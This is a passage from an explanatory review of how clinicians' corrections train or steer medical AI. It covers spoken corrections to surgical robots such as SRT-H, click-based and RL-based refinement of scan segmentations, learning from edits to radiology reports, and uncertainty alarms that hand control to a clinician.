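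A spoken correction can therefore only produce movements that resemble ones already demonstrated. To include corrections in the data, the operators who recorded demonstrations for Shi and colleagues said each step aloud before performing it with the robot's arms. They pressed one pedal for an ordinary step and another for a correction. The software discarded the segment before each correction so that the policy would learn the correction but not the mistake. The researchers also watched early policies fail, noted the instructions they wished they could give the robot, and recorded demonstrations of them. The final data for packing a bag contained 1,200 different instructions.

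| Task | Success at the last stage, before any corrections | Gain while a person gave spoken corrections | Gain after retraining, with nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects in a bag | 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Mixing nuts and sweets in a bag | 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

The gains are ranges because the researchers measured each stage of a task separately. The improvement "from 15% to 50%" in their introduction refers to the smallest and largest gains, not to results before and after.

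Retraining kept most of the improvement from live corrections on two of the tasks, but about half on the nut mix. Shi and colleagues note that some mistakes in that task, such as pouring nuts onto the table, are irreversible, and that a person can speak up before they happen. The retrained policy may have been better at repairing mistakes than at anticipating them, which would be a serious weakness in surgery. This is only a guess, because each figure is based on just 20 attempts.

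The robot often failed even when a person could override any instruction. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy, which spoken corrections don't train.

### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then applied the design to one phase of gallbladder removal. Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and Chelsea Finn worked on both this system and the household robot. In this phase, the surgeon has to clip two tubes shut before cutting them: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The robot, a dVRK, grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then clips and cuts the right tube in the same way. The phase has 17 tasks, counting the return to the starting position after each clip and cut.

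The high-level policy outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a *correction flag*. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction when the flag is true and the task instruction when it is false. For example, if the clip applier overshoots the duct, the flag should switch to true, the applier should move back, and the flag should then return to false so that clipping can continue.

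SRT-H uses imitation learning, not RL, at both levels, and Shahid and colleagues also class it as imitation learning in their review.

The examples came from about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 ex vivo pig gallbladders. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *ImitateCholec* that the demonstrators could repeat each task many times on the same organ because they used clips that did not lock and did not fully close the scissors. They clipped or cut the tissue only on the last repetition. The demonstrations total about 20 hours, an average of four seconds each.

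In some of the demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, as if it had missed its grasp or gone in crooked, then recovered and finished the task. In training, the flag was true for these recordings and false for the ordinary ones. Axel Krieger, who led the team, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that anticipating the robot's mistakes was probably the most complex part of the work. The staged recoveries cover only the mistakes that people think of.

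The finished system completed all 17 tasks on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had trained on, without human intervention. With only eight trials, its true failure rate could still be about 30%. The robot did pause for people to load clips and change instruments, though, as a surgical nurse would, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the paper.

The organs were also easier to operate on than those of many patients. People dissected the tissue around the two tubes before recording the training data, and they excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A surgeon would be especially likely to speak up when the anatomy is abnormal, but the low-level policy would have no demonstrations of what to do next.

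### Human corrections and self-corrections

The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) described an operation done without human help, in which the robot also "responded to and learned from voice commands". These claims cannot both be true of the eight tests. The article combines events that happened at different times.

People corrected the robot by voice during training. Krieger gave an example in Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025). The robot would announce a plan to cut the left artery, and the researchers would tell it to place the clip instead. The team used such corrections to fine-tune the high-level policy, as Shi and colleagues had done.

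In the tests, the high-level policy issued the corrections itself, with no spoken input from anyone, and it was not updated. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show it redirecting a clip applier that had reached for both tubes at once, one that had overshot its target, and a grasper that had missed the gallbladder. The tests show that the robot could recover from its own small mistakes, but not how well it would follow a surgeon's corrections.

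The robot had also trained on staged recoveries, so it is unclear from the eight successes how much the spoken corrections contributed. Measuring their contribution requires a comparison with a robot trained on the same demonstrations but not fine-tuned on speech. Kim, Chen and colleagues included this version in their comparisons, along with versions that had no corrective instructions or no cameras on the instruments.

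Hansen and colleagues state that two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the demonstrations, after training by a surgical resident. Popular accounts are looser on this point too. The Robot Report says the robot learned from videos of university surgeons, and Krieger himself spoke of watching experts. Demonstrations by trained assistants may be good enough for placing clips. But an imitation policy copies the habits of its demonstrators, so a surgeon correcting SRT-H by voice could choose among those habits but could not add a better one.

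Individual self-corrections were often wrong. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy was 97% accurate for the next task, 95% for the flag and 70% for the choice among 18 corrective instructions. The policy made a new decision every three seconds, so if its errors were evenly spread, the flag would be wrong about once a minute. The robot can tolerate this during ordinary movement, because three seconds of a slightly wrong movement rarely does lasting harm and the next decision can reverse it, but no later decision can reverse a cut through the wrong tube.

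### What a sentence leaves out

"Move the left gripper closer to me" specifies an instrument and a direction but no distance, speed or force. The low-level policy has to infer these from the demonstrations, so the gripper will travel roughly as far as the demonstrators moved it after similar words in a similar view. A surgeon who wanted half that distance can only give another spoken correction. Force is even harder to correct because the recordings that Hansen and colleagues describe consist of video and the positions and angles of the instruments, so the policy would have no force measurements to link to "pull more gently".

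One remedy is to assign sizes to words such as "slightly" and "much". *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for general-purpose robots. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the direction, the time window and one of three sizes. "Slightly" means 30% to 50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 50% to 80%, and "much" means 80% to 100%. The software adds this push to the policy's actions in that window, and the push rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. If the largest step is 1 mm, the window has 20 steps, and the push rises and falls steadily, "slightly" would add about 4 mm in total and "much" about 9 mm.

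After the researchers moved a robot's base, giving it one sentence of correction for each failing run raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero because the robot had lost track of the plan, which no extra push could restore. Across two robot models, only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions involved an error in how far or how hard to move. In most of the others, the robot went for the wrong thing.

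A two-level policy has roughly the opposite strengths. A spoken correction such as "Don't cut, place the clip" changes the plan, and it works because the robot already has a skill for placing clips. Spoken corrections to this kind of policy are poor at conveying small adjustments such as "2 mm less". A surgical robot would probably need both kinds of policy, or a surgeon who chooses the step by voice and makes fine adjustments with the handles.

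Words for positions can also mislead. About half of the failures that Kwon and colleagues found, the largest group, came from phrases like "the middle bowl". The person meant the middle bowl in the row on the table, but the robot took the bowl in the middle of the picture. Surgery has a similar ambiguity, because "left" in anatomy means the patient's left, while SRT-H's "left tube" is the one on the left of the picture.

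A sentence that corrects one attempt can spoil another. Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction on all 50 simulated attempts at putting a mug in a microwave. With the correction, 5 of the 9 failed attempts succeeded, but 8 of the 41 successful attempts failed. A surgeon's "a bit further down" may be right for one patient's anatomy and wrong for the next, and retraining on it assumes that the policy can distinguish these situations from the images.

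### Misheard and late

Software that takes spoken corrections first has to recognise the words. In *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a voice system that lets a surgeon call up scans and 3D models during robotic surgery. Its speech recogniser turned "CT" into "city" and "coronal", the name of a viewing plane, into words related to COVID. Even when transcribed correctly, "zoom in" was ambiguous because it could apply to the scan or the 3D model. A language model repairs such commands by using the last three commands to infer what the surgeon probably meant.

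A system can reasonably guess at an unclear spoken command when the worst outcome is the wrong picture on a screen. If it controls surgical instruments, confusing "clip" with "cut" could do permanent damage, so a plausible guess may be more dangerous than asking the surgeon to repeat the command. If the system also learns from corrections, a misheard one would enter the training data as the right answer for those images.

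Speech is also slow. "Move the left gripper closer to me" takes about three seconds to say, and Park and colleagues' system waits for four seconds of silence before it treats a command as finished. In those seven seconds, the guidewire in the thrombectomy phantom could travel 28 cm at top speed, two-thirds of its route. *Yell At Your Robot* partly avoids this problem by having the person say "stop" first, so that the robot is still while they finish the command. Running the robot slowly also helps. Krieger said that his team ran SRT-H slowly so that they could intervene, and it took about 41% longer than a surgeon.

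Delay is a problem even when spoken commands do not move anything. *SCOPE* (2025) outlines instruments and anatomy in surgical video on spoken request. It worked in a mock procedure, but its developers list faster response as one of the improvements still needed.

### Spoken requests in 2026

In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy by imitation to control the surgical camera in response to six spoken requests. The training data were 235 short demonstrations, about 40 minutes in all. There is no high-level policy, so the surgeon gives the instructions that one would otherwise give. In tests on a phantom of the abdomen, with ten attempts per request, the camera focused on a chosen area, moved back for an overview and stopped every time. Finding an instrument's tip and following it each succeeded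 in 8 of 10 attempts, and levelling the horizon succeeded in 5.

Successful attempts at levelling took 36 seconds on average, compared with under 10 for a person, which is long enough for a surgeon to give up and do it by hand. "Stop" was also a learned behaviour. Its ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so a surgeon would still want a stop command that bypasses the policy.

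The policy receives only the current image, so it has no record of where the camera has just been. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of the failures to this limitation. It would also make the policy hard to correct by voice, because an instruction like "a bit more" depends on the last movement. The researchers plan to add that history, but their policy does not learn from what the surgeon says.

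Outside surgery, *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot that stores spoken corrections. When a step fails, the person says something like "grasp the cup from the top". The system writes this into a file for that skill and builds a new policy from the file. It can then reuse the file for a similar task, such as standing a box on a shelf. If this worked in an operating theatre, a correction to the first clip could improve the second one on the same patient, whereas the fine-tuning in *Yell At Your Robot* happens only after a round of feedback ends.

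## Correcting image analysis with clicks and edits

A mouse click on a scan marks an exact spot, whereas a robot has to infer the distance from a spoken correction such as "a bit further down". Radiologists can use clicks to correct a *segmentation*, the outline of an organ or tumour. Marinov, Jäger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Interactive Segmentation of Medical Images*, report that marking the tumours by hand on one combined PET and CT scan can take up to an hour, and that an interactive tool cut this to about three minutes. Radiologists also correct drafts of written reports, and researchers have applied RL to both tasks.

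### Outlining as a sequence of decisions

In *Iteratively-Refined Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2019) treated the correction of an outline as an RL problem. The software gives each voxel, a small block of the three-dimensional scan, a probability of belonging to the tumour, and adjusts these probabilities after each round of clicks.

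The state of a voxel consists of its brightness, its current probability of being tumour, and its distance from the nearest click of each kind. One kind of click marks tumour that the software missed, and the other marks healthy tissue that it wrongly included. The software measures the distance between two points as the total change in brightness along the path where that total is smallest. A click inside a uniform tumour is therefore close to the rest of the tumour but far from the tissue just outside it.

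Each action raises or lowers a voxel's probability by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, keeping it between 0 and 1. After shrinking, each scan had about 90,000 voxels, so a single policy acting on all of them at once would have to choose among 6 to the power of 90,000 combinations. Liao and colleagues avoided this by using multi-agent RL, in which each voxel is a separate agent and all the agents share the same policy. The network also uses information from neighbouring voxels to choose each action.

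The reward is the fall in cross-entropy since the previous round. For a voxel with probability p, the cross-entropy is −log p if the voxel really belongs to the tumour and −log(1 − p) if it does not. Suppose a tumour voxel starts at 0.3, so the software has left it out of the outline. The user clicks nearby, and the policy raises the probability by 0.4. After another click, it adds 0.2:

| | Probability | Cross-entropy | Reward |
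|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 1.20 | – |
| After round 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| After round 2 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

If the voxel were healthy tissue, the reward for the same first step would be −0.85. Without discounting, the rewards always add up to the starting error minus the final error, here 1.10. Liao and colleagues discounted each later round by a factor of 0.95, which lowers the total to 1.09 and slightly favours fixing the voxel early.

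Computing this reward requires the correct outline, which exists only for scans that experts have marked. The policy therefore stays fixed on a new patient's scan, and each click is only an action correction.

### Simulated clicks and their results

Liao and colleagues simulated the radiologists' clicks in these experiments because, they explain, using real physicians would have taken too much labour. In each round, a program compared the current outline with the correct one and clicked on the centres of the five largest errors. It shifted each click by up to three voxels in each direction to imitate an unsteady hand. Each scan went through five rounds, for a total of 25 clicks.

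The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. Two outlines of 100 voxels each that share 90 voxels score 90%. On MRI scans of brain tumours, the clicks raised the score from 77.2% to 88.5%. The score rose from 79.6% to 86.9% for the left atrium of the heart, and from 79.3% to 82.7% for the prostate. The test sets contained 40 brain scans, 4 heart scans and 16 prostate scans, so the heart result is very weak evidence.

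The clicks did not produce all of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the click information with random noise, five rounds of adjustment still raised the tumour score to 80.8%. Clicks at random positions lowered the score to 72.8%, below that of the software's initial outline.

RL itself seems to have helped mainly in the later rounds. DeepIGeoS, which was trained without RL on the same basic network, scored 85.6% after five clicks, against 84.4% for the RL method. It then hardly improved, finishing at 85.8%.

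Ma, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary-aware Supervoxel-level Iteratively Refined Interactive 3D Image Segmentation*, extended the method. Their system, BS-IRIS, needs no initial outline and starts every voxel at 0.5. It spreads each click over a patch of similar voxels and gives extra reward for getting the edge right. A program again supplied the clicks, six in each of four rounds. The last column gives the average number of clicks that each method needed to pass a fixed score:

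| Structure | Liao and colleagues, 24 clicks | BS-IRIS, 24 clicks | Clicks needed, Liao / BS-IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, 2015 data | 89.5% | 90.8% | 15 / 12 (to pass 88%) |
| Brain tumour, 2019 data | 91.3% | 92.0% | 16 / 10 (to pass 90%) |
| Left atrium | 87.2% | 89.0% | 18 / 13 (to pass 86%) |
| Prostate | 86.0% | 87.2% | 27 / 16 (to pass 86%) |

The gains in accuracy are small, but a radiologist would notice the reduction in clicks if it also held for human clicks. Spreading the clicks over patches probably helps when human clicks are imprecise. When the program shifted its clicks by up to seven voxels, BS-IRIS still scored 89.7% on the 2015 tumours, while a version that used only the clicked points fell to 86.5%.

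The test also favours the method in other ways. The program finds the largest errors instantly and never mistakes tumour for healthy tissue. It also places six clicks at a time, whereas a person would probably check the result after each one. When the program instead placed one click in each of 24 rounds, the score fell from 90.8% to 89.5%. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) describes RClicks, a project that collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulated user. That user needed roughly 5% to 29% more clicks than conventional simulated users to reach the same accuracy.

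RL soon lost its lead to a method that did not use it. Two of the new method's five developers had also worked on BS-IRIS. In *Transforming the Interactive Segmentation for Medical Imaging*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used a transformer, a type of neural network, to compare each voxel with the clicked ones and copy the label of the most similar. With ten simulated clicks, the method scored 85.1% on lung tumours, against 81.7% for BS-IRIS, and it also scored higher on colon tumours, the pancreas and pancreatic tumours. BS-IRIS was designed for more than twice as many clicks, so the comparison may be a little unfair to it.

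### What reinforcement learning does in newer tools

Many recent models take clicks as an extra input. The network in *K-Prism* (2025) receives the scan, the positive and negative clicks, and the previous outline, which is nearly the same information as the state Liao and colleagues used. The model in *UniPro* (2026) can outline a structure from clicks alone or use them to refine an outline it has already produced. *Clore* (2026) applies the idea to pathology images. After a set number of clicks, its software works on a small patch around the remaining error. The software in *U-CFR* (2026) saves the user some work by adding clicks where its prediction is uncertain. In all four designs, a user's click changes the outline but not the model's parameters.

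RL has meanwhile moved to a different job, which is deciding where to click. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSAM-Agent*, trained a model that handles both images and text to operate a separate segmentation tool. The model draws a box or places a click, looks at the resulting outline, and continues until it chooses to stop. Apart from a small reward for using the tool in the proper format, it earns

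quality of the final outline + bonus for improvements − penalty for overshooting − cost of each action

The overshooting penalty applies when the model continues past its best outline. If the overlap score reaches 0.85 and then falls to 0.80, the penalty is based on the 0.05 drop. This teaches the model when to stop, which it must judge from the image when there is no correct outline for comparison. Before RL, the model learned by imitation from about 449,000 training samples. Liu and colleagues call the underlying click sequences "expert-curated", but a program generated them from reference outlines, with no clinician making the corrections.

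In *Beyond Manual Annotation*, Zhang (2025) asks an expert only whether each new outline is better or worse than the last. A policy chooses where to click, software extends the click's label to similar-looking regions, and the expert's judgment becomes a reward of +1 or −1. This is evaluative feedback, like the button presses in COACH. The clicking policy changes after every judgment, and a separate segmentation network retrains on the resulting outlines at the end of each round.

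The expert was again a program, which rated an outline better whenever its Dice score rose, even by an amount too small for a person to see. The design also requires many verdicts of "better" or "worse". With five clicks per image in each of five rounds, the 780 breast ultrasound images alone required 19,500. In an annotation study that Sporring cites, people took about four seconds to decide that an outline needed no clicks. At that speed, a radiologist would need almost 22 hours to give all the verdicts for these images.

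### Learning while someone corrects

A few tools do change their parameters while people use them. Marinov and colleagues reviewed 121 methods, up to July 2023, and their tables list only nine as learning online. Sporring points out that even a change in parameters may serve only the current image. BIFSeg, for instance, retrains its network on the user's box and scribbles to improve the outline of one scan. With two clinical users, it scored 87.5% on the core of brain tumours, against 85.9% for a conventional refinement method given the same scribbles.

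RootPainter3D is the best example of a tool that learned from a real clinician over many cases. One physician outlined 933 hearts on CT scans by correcting the model's outlines while it continued to train on the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand. These timings exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more, and results from one physician don't show how much time others would save. The physician was also building a collection of outlines, which is a calmer task than reading scans for diagnosis.

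Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *You Point, I Learn*, went further and updated the model after every click. The process runs as follows:

1. The user clicks on an error, and the model draws a new outline with its existing parameters.
2. The software treats the new outline as the right answer, compares the previous outline with it and updates the parameters.
3. The updated model draws the outline again, and the user makes the next click.
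4. When the user has finished, the software trains the model on the final outline before the next image.

The new outline may itself be partly wrong, so Xu and colleagues added a loss that counts errors near the click most heavily. A pixel at the click has a weight of 1, one three pixels away has a weight of 0.61, and one six pixels away has a weight of 0.14. The loss also ignores pixels that should have a different label from the click.

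One test used a model trained on one type of MRI image and applied to another, a mismatch that is common when a hospital uses different equipment or settings. After ten simulated clicks per image, the model scored 62.5% without updates, 78.9% when updated only between images, and 88.0% when also updated after every click. Updating also raised the score after a single click from 20.7% to 71.2%. This gain reflects what the model had learned from earlier patients, since it had received almost no help with the current one.

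Updating the model between clicks without the special loss gave a score of 48.9% after ten clicks, well below that of the fixed model. When 40% of the clicks had the wrong label, the full method scored 74.6%, against 43.9% for the fixed model. These tests used only the slice with the largest lesion from each scan, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would correct a whole scan.

An update took at most 0.41 seconds on an ordinary processor, which a radiologist would hardly notice. This is much easier than updating a guidewire policy because a segmentation model can learn directly from a corrected outline, without a reward, and a single outline labels every pixel. Neither RootPainter3D nor the method of Xu and colleagues uses RL, and it is not obvious what RL would add when the user has already supplied the answer.

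### Learning from edits to reports

RL has a larger role in drafting written reports because a report has no single correct version. Software that drafts reports usually learns first by imitating old ones, which rewards familiar wording as well as correct findings. Researchers then use RL or related methods to favour drafts that radiologists would prefer, though the preferences often come from formulas or the model itself.

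*Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) represents a user's preferences as a list of weights. If a draft scores 0.8 for clinical accuracy and 0.5 for fluency, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give it a reward of 0.71. During training, the software picks the weights at random, so the model learns to write for many preferences. A user can then change the output by choosing new weights, without retraining the model, just as a click on a scan does.

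In *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) have the model repeatedly write varied reports, evaluate them and train on the resulting preferences. "Online" here means that the model keeps producing new training data, not that a radiologist is correcting it at work.

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) brings edits into RL training. In GRPO, the algorithm it builds on, a model writes several reports for the same X-ray, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If none of the drafts mentions a small fracture, training can't reinforce mentioning it. EditGRPO corrects individual sentences in the drafts during training, so the model can also learn from better reports than it wrote. Scores on clinical measures rose by an average of 3.4% across four datasets. The corrections and the learning both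 happen before anyone uses the model to read a patient's X-ray.

An artificial edit can be correct in itself and still train a model on a report that contains other errors. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) includes a check of 70 pairs of reports, each with one version that the model is trained to prefer. Reviewers judged the edit to the targeted finding in 69 pairs and found it correct in 68. They called the preferred report as a whole clinically correct in only 62 of the 70 pairs. In the other eight, training would favour a report with a known or possible error elsewhere.

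Several projects use real judgements from radiologists for testing rather than training. For *CRIMSON* (2026), three chest and heart radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases, to check whether an automatic score agreed with them. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), clinicians corrected model-drafted chest X-ray reports. For 80% of the cases in one dataset, at least one radiologist then rated the corrected report at least as good as the original human one. The edits improved those reports, and the study used the edits to measure how well clinicians and the model worked together.

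Senior radiologists also produce edits in their ordinary work when they revise preliminary reports. *RADAR* (2026) turns such revisions of CT reports into a benchmark. A language model found the differences between the two versions, and a radiologist checked them. *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (2026) describes a system that learns written rules for revising drafts, such as when to add a missing measurement. Code simulates the edits while the system learns. The system then applies the rules to each new draft and leaves it unchanged if it finds no valid edit.

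None of these report systems learns from a radiologist during a reading session. Saving each edit and training on it overnight, as a between-procedure update, would be technically easy, but edits are harder to interpret than clicks. A radiologist may leave a sentence unchanged because it is correct, because they overlooked it, or because the draft swayed them. Some edits also depend on information the model never received. RADAR's developers left out edits about changes since an earlier examination, because nobody can verify them from a single scan. A model trained on such edits could learn to write that a tumour has grown without seeing the earlier scan.

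## Deciding when the clinician should step in

A surgical robot, unlike software that outlines structures on scans, keeps moving while people check its work, so a person or a monitoring system has to notice trouble early enough for a clinician's takeover to help.

In most experiments so far, people had to notice when to step in, as the operators did in the thrombectomy phantom experiment. A clinician who watches throughout can react to things the policy does not observe, such as a change in the patient's condition. But watching occupies the clinician even when nothing goes wrong. The clinician also has to guess what the robot will do next, because taking over after the damage is done is no use. Clinicians typically fail by taking over too late, which is more likely when they react slowly or their attention wanders.

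Alternatively, the system can estimate its own risk of failure and alert the clinician when the risk is high. This frees the clinician for other work between alerts, but only if the estimates are accurate. False alarms interrupt that work unnecessarily, and a missed failure is more dangerous than under constant supervision because the clinician may not be watching.

### A robot that asks for help

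In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues built a system of this kind on the dVRK. The robot grips a piece of tissue at one point and moves it until the tissue matches a target shape. Its policy, an existing network called DeformerNet, was trained only on a simulated soft box. On ex vivo chicken muscle, with good grasp points and simple target shapes, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. With poor grasp points, unfamiliar tissue shapes or targets that needed several movements in sequence, it succeeded in 1 of 15.

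To estimate the risk, the researchers trained five copies of the network on the same data from different random starting points. The robot follows the average of their outputs. The copies tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones, and for position the measure of disagreement is

variance = average of (each copy's movement − average movement)²

Suppose the copies output tissue movements of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 mm. The average is 5 mm and the variance is 2. After the first movement, they output 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 mm, so the variance falls to 0.8, a change of −1.2. If they had output 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm, the variance would still be 2 and the change would be zero. For rotation, the software uses the average angle between each copy's output and the mean.

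The change in variance after the first movement distinguished successful trials from failures much better than the variance itself. The KL divergence between the two groups was 3.1 for the change in position variance and 0.36 for the position variance. The variance usually fell sharply at the start of a successful trial, so the robot asks for help if the drop is too small. The researchers used 30 calibration trials to set the thresholds at −0.310 for position and −0.487 for rotation.

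When the alarm went off, a person took over with the dVRK's handles and finished the task. The policy did not learn from the intervention.

The main test consisted of 40 trials on ex vivo tissue, half on chicken and half on beef, with the same thresholds for both. Without help, the policy failed in 21 of them:

| Alarm signal | Failures caught, out of 21 | Failures missed | False alarms, out of 19 |
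|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Either one | 20 | 1 | 9 |

With the position or the rotation signal alone, 95% of trials succeeded, compared with 47.5% for the unaided policy. However, people finished 23 of the 40 trials under the position signal, and handing every trial to a person might have scored even higher. The study also reports autonomous manipulation in about 78.9% of trials, but this counts only the 19 trials that needed no help, 15 of which succeeded. The robot succeeded alone in 37.5% of all 40 trials.

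In another ten trials, a person controlled one arm while the policy controlled the other. Every trial succeeded under both signals. The position signal triggered seven requests for help when only one trial needed it, while the rotation signal triggered one, correctly. The position signal therefore did worse on this task, although it had done better on the previous one. Ten trials, only one of which needed help, are too few to recalibrate either signal.

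### When failures are rare

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed failures. Thompson and colleagues propose choosing the threshold that minimises

missed failures + P × false alarms

where P is the probability that a false alarm causes a failure somewhere else, for instance by calling a surgeon away from another patient. In the 40 trials, using either signal instead of position alone caught one more failure and added five false alarms. By this formula, the exchange is worthwhile if P is below 20%.

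But the policy failed in more than half of those trials, and a policy fit for surgery would fail far less often. Suppose it fails in 20 of 1,000 manipulations and the alarm's error rates stay the same. The position signal would then catch 18 failures, miss 2 and raise 206 false alarms. Sounding the alarm when either signal fires would catch 19, miss 1 and raise 464 false alarms. Catching the extra failure now adds about 258 false alarms, so P would have to be below about 0.4%. Even with the position signal alone, only 8% of alarms would be real, and a surgeon might soon stop trusting them.

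False alarms can also corrupt learning. RLIF penalises the step before each takeover, so it would penalise a good action whenever a false alarm led to a takeover.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better signal. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show next, given the recent images and the robot's commands. The alarm score rises as the real image departs from what the model would predict.

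The threshold was the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs of the policy, and no failed runs were used to set it. If a new successful run resembles those 19, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking with theirs, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. A limit of 1 in 100 would require 99 successful runs. This method doesn't limit missed failures, and its limit on false alarms is not guaranteed if the next patient's tissue looks different.

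The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks and two on a real dVRK with synthetic tissue. With a camera on the instrument's wrist, the method caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. In the imagined 1,000 manipulations, it would catch 19 of the 20 failures and raise about 25 false alarms. But with only 80 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 9%, which would mean about 85 false alarms. With a fixed camera, the method caught only 46.2% of failures, so the result depends on a wrist camera that a hospital's robot may not have.

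In the same tests, a version of the disagreement signal from Thompson and colleagues caught 32.2% of failures. This version used three copies of a different policy, so the tests did not evaluate the original system, but the result is a reason to doubt that the signal works on other tasks.

### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm can still come too late to be useful. The wrist-camera alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, and the person answering it then needs time to look at the scene and decide what to do.

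*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer delay. The researchers trained several copies of a policy to push a needle through tissue in a simulator, and designed the system to return control to the surgeon when the copies disagreed more than usual. In one test, the robot dropped the needle at step 8, but the alarm came at step 30. The researchers suggest that the instrument or the phantom mostly hid the needle, so the images looked normal. They let the policy continue after each alarm, so the experiment did not test a handover.

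Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. If the needle can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the copies may disagree even though both routes are safe. They may also agree on a harmful movement if they all learned the same mistake from the same data. Empleo and colleagues therefore added a filter that keeps the instrument inside a fixed region around the stitch, whether or not the alarm goes off. Because of limits in the simulator, they could test the filter only on a recorded movement.

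Force measurements may reveal problems that are not visible in images. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot inserts plugs into sockets. Its policy predicts both its movement and the forces on its gripper, and the robot pauses and asks for help if the measured forces differ too much from the prediction. With thresholds chosen to catch every failure, 98.8% of alarms were real on average. But the policy failed in 32% to 96% of attempts, depending on the task, and most alarms tend to be real when failures are that common. A surgical version would also need to measure force.

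### A second agent that intervenes first

An alarm can also call a second agent instead of a person. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent to rescue the policy during RL training. Their system extends HIL-SERL, the two-buffer method in which a person decides when to take over.

The second agent looks for lack of progress. A network trained on successful and failed runs estimates a value V for each situation, which should rise from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. The agent's measure of risk is

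risk = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − rise in V at the step i steps ago)

with i running from 0 to 7. If V has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, the risk is about 0.02. If V has been rising by 0.01 a step and has now reached 0.3, the risk is about −0.02. A second network learns to predict this number, and the agent steps in when the prediction reaches zero. In effect, it acts when recent progress averages less than half a percent of the task per step.

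It then searches a memory of earlier runs for the most similar bad situation, and uses a good situation that followed it as the goal. A recovery policy moves the robot towards that goal with a sequence of eight actions. These actions enter the replay buffer, so the main policy can learn from them. A person can still take over when the situation is unsafe or unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers tested UniIntervene on one robot arm with five general manipulation tasks, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel. People controlled 34.3% of the steps when training with HIL-SERL and 14.6% with UniIntervene, a reported reduction of 57%. After training, the success rate was 81% with HIL-SERL and 88% with UniIntervene, a reported relative improvement of 8.6%. With 100 attempts per method, that difference could be due to chance. The reduction in human control is much larger,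 but it covers only the time people spent steering, and someone still had to watch for unsafe situations.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replaced the fixed trigger with an agent that learns during training which controller to use. It can let the RL policy control the robot, steer the robot back towards a recorded demonstration, or run a task-specific program that combines basic movements using the estimated positions of objects. At intervals, the software runs the policy without help to measure how much it has improved. These periods grow longer if the policy keeps making progress and shorter if it strays too far from the demonstration.

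The researchers compared the methods on five tasks, again general ones, with 60 attempts per task:

| Method | Success after training | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The original UniIntervene did not improve success here, although it again reduced human control. With the new version, interventions still controlled 56% of the steps during training, and nearly all of them came from software. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned. When the researchers removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked. Much of the saving in human effort at the controls therefore depends on engineers being able to write a program for the task in advance.

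### What would have to hold in surgery

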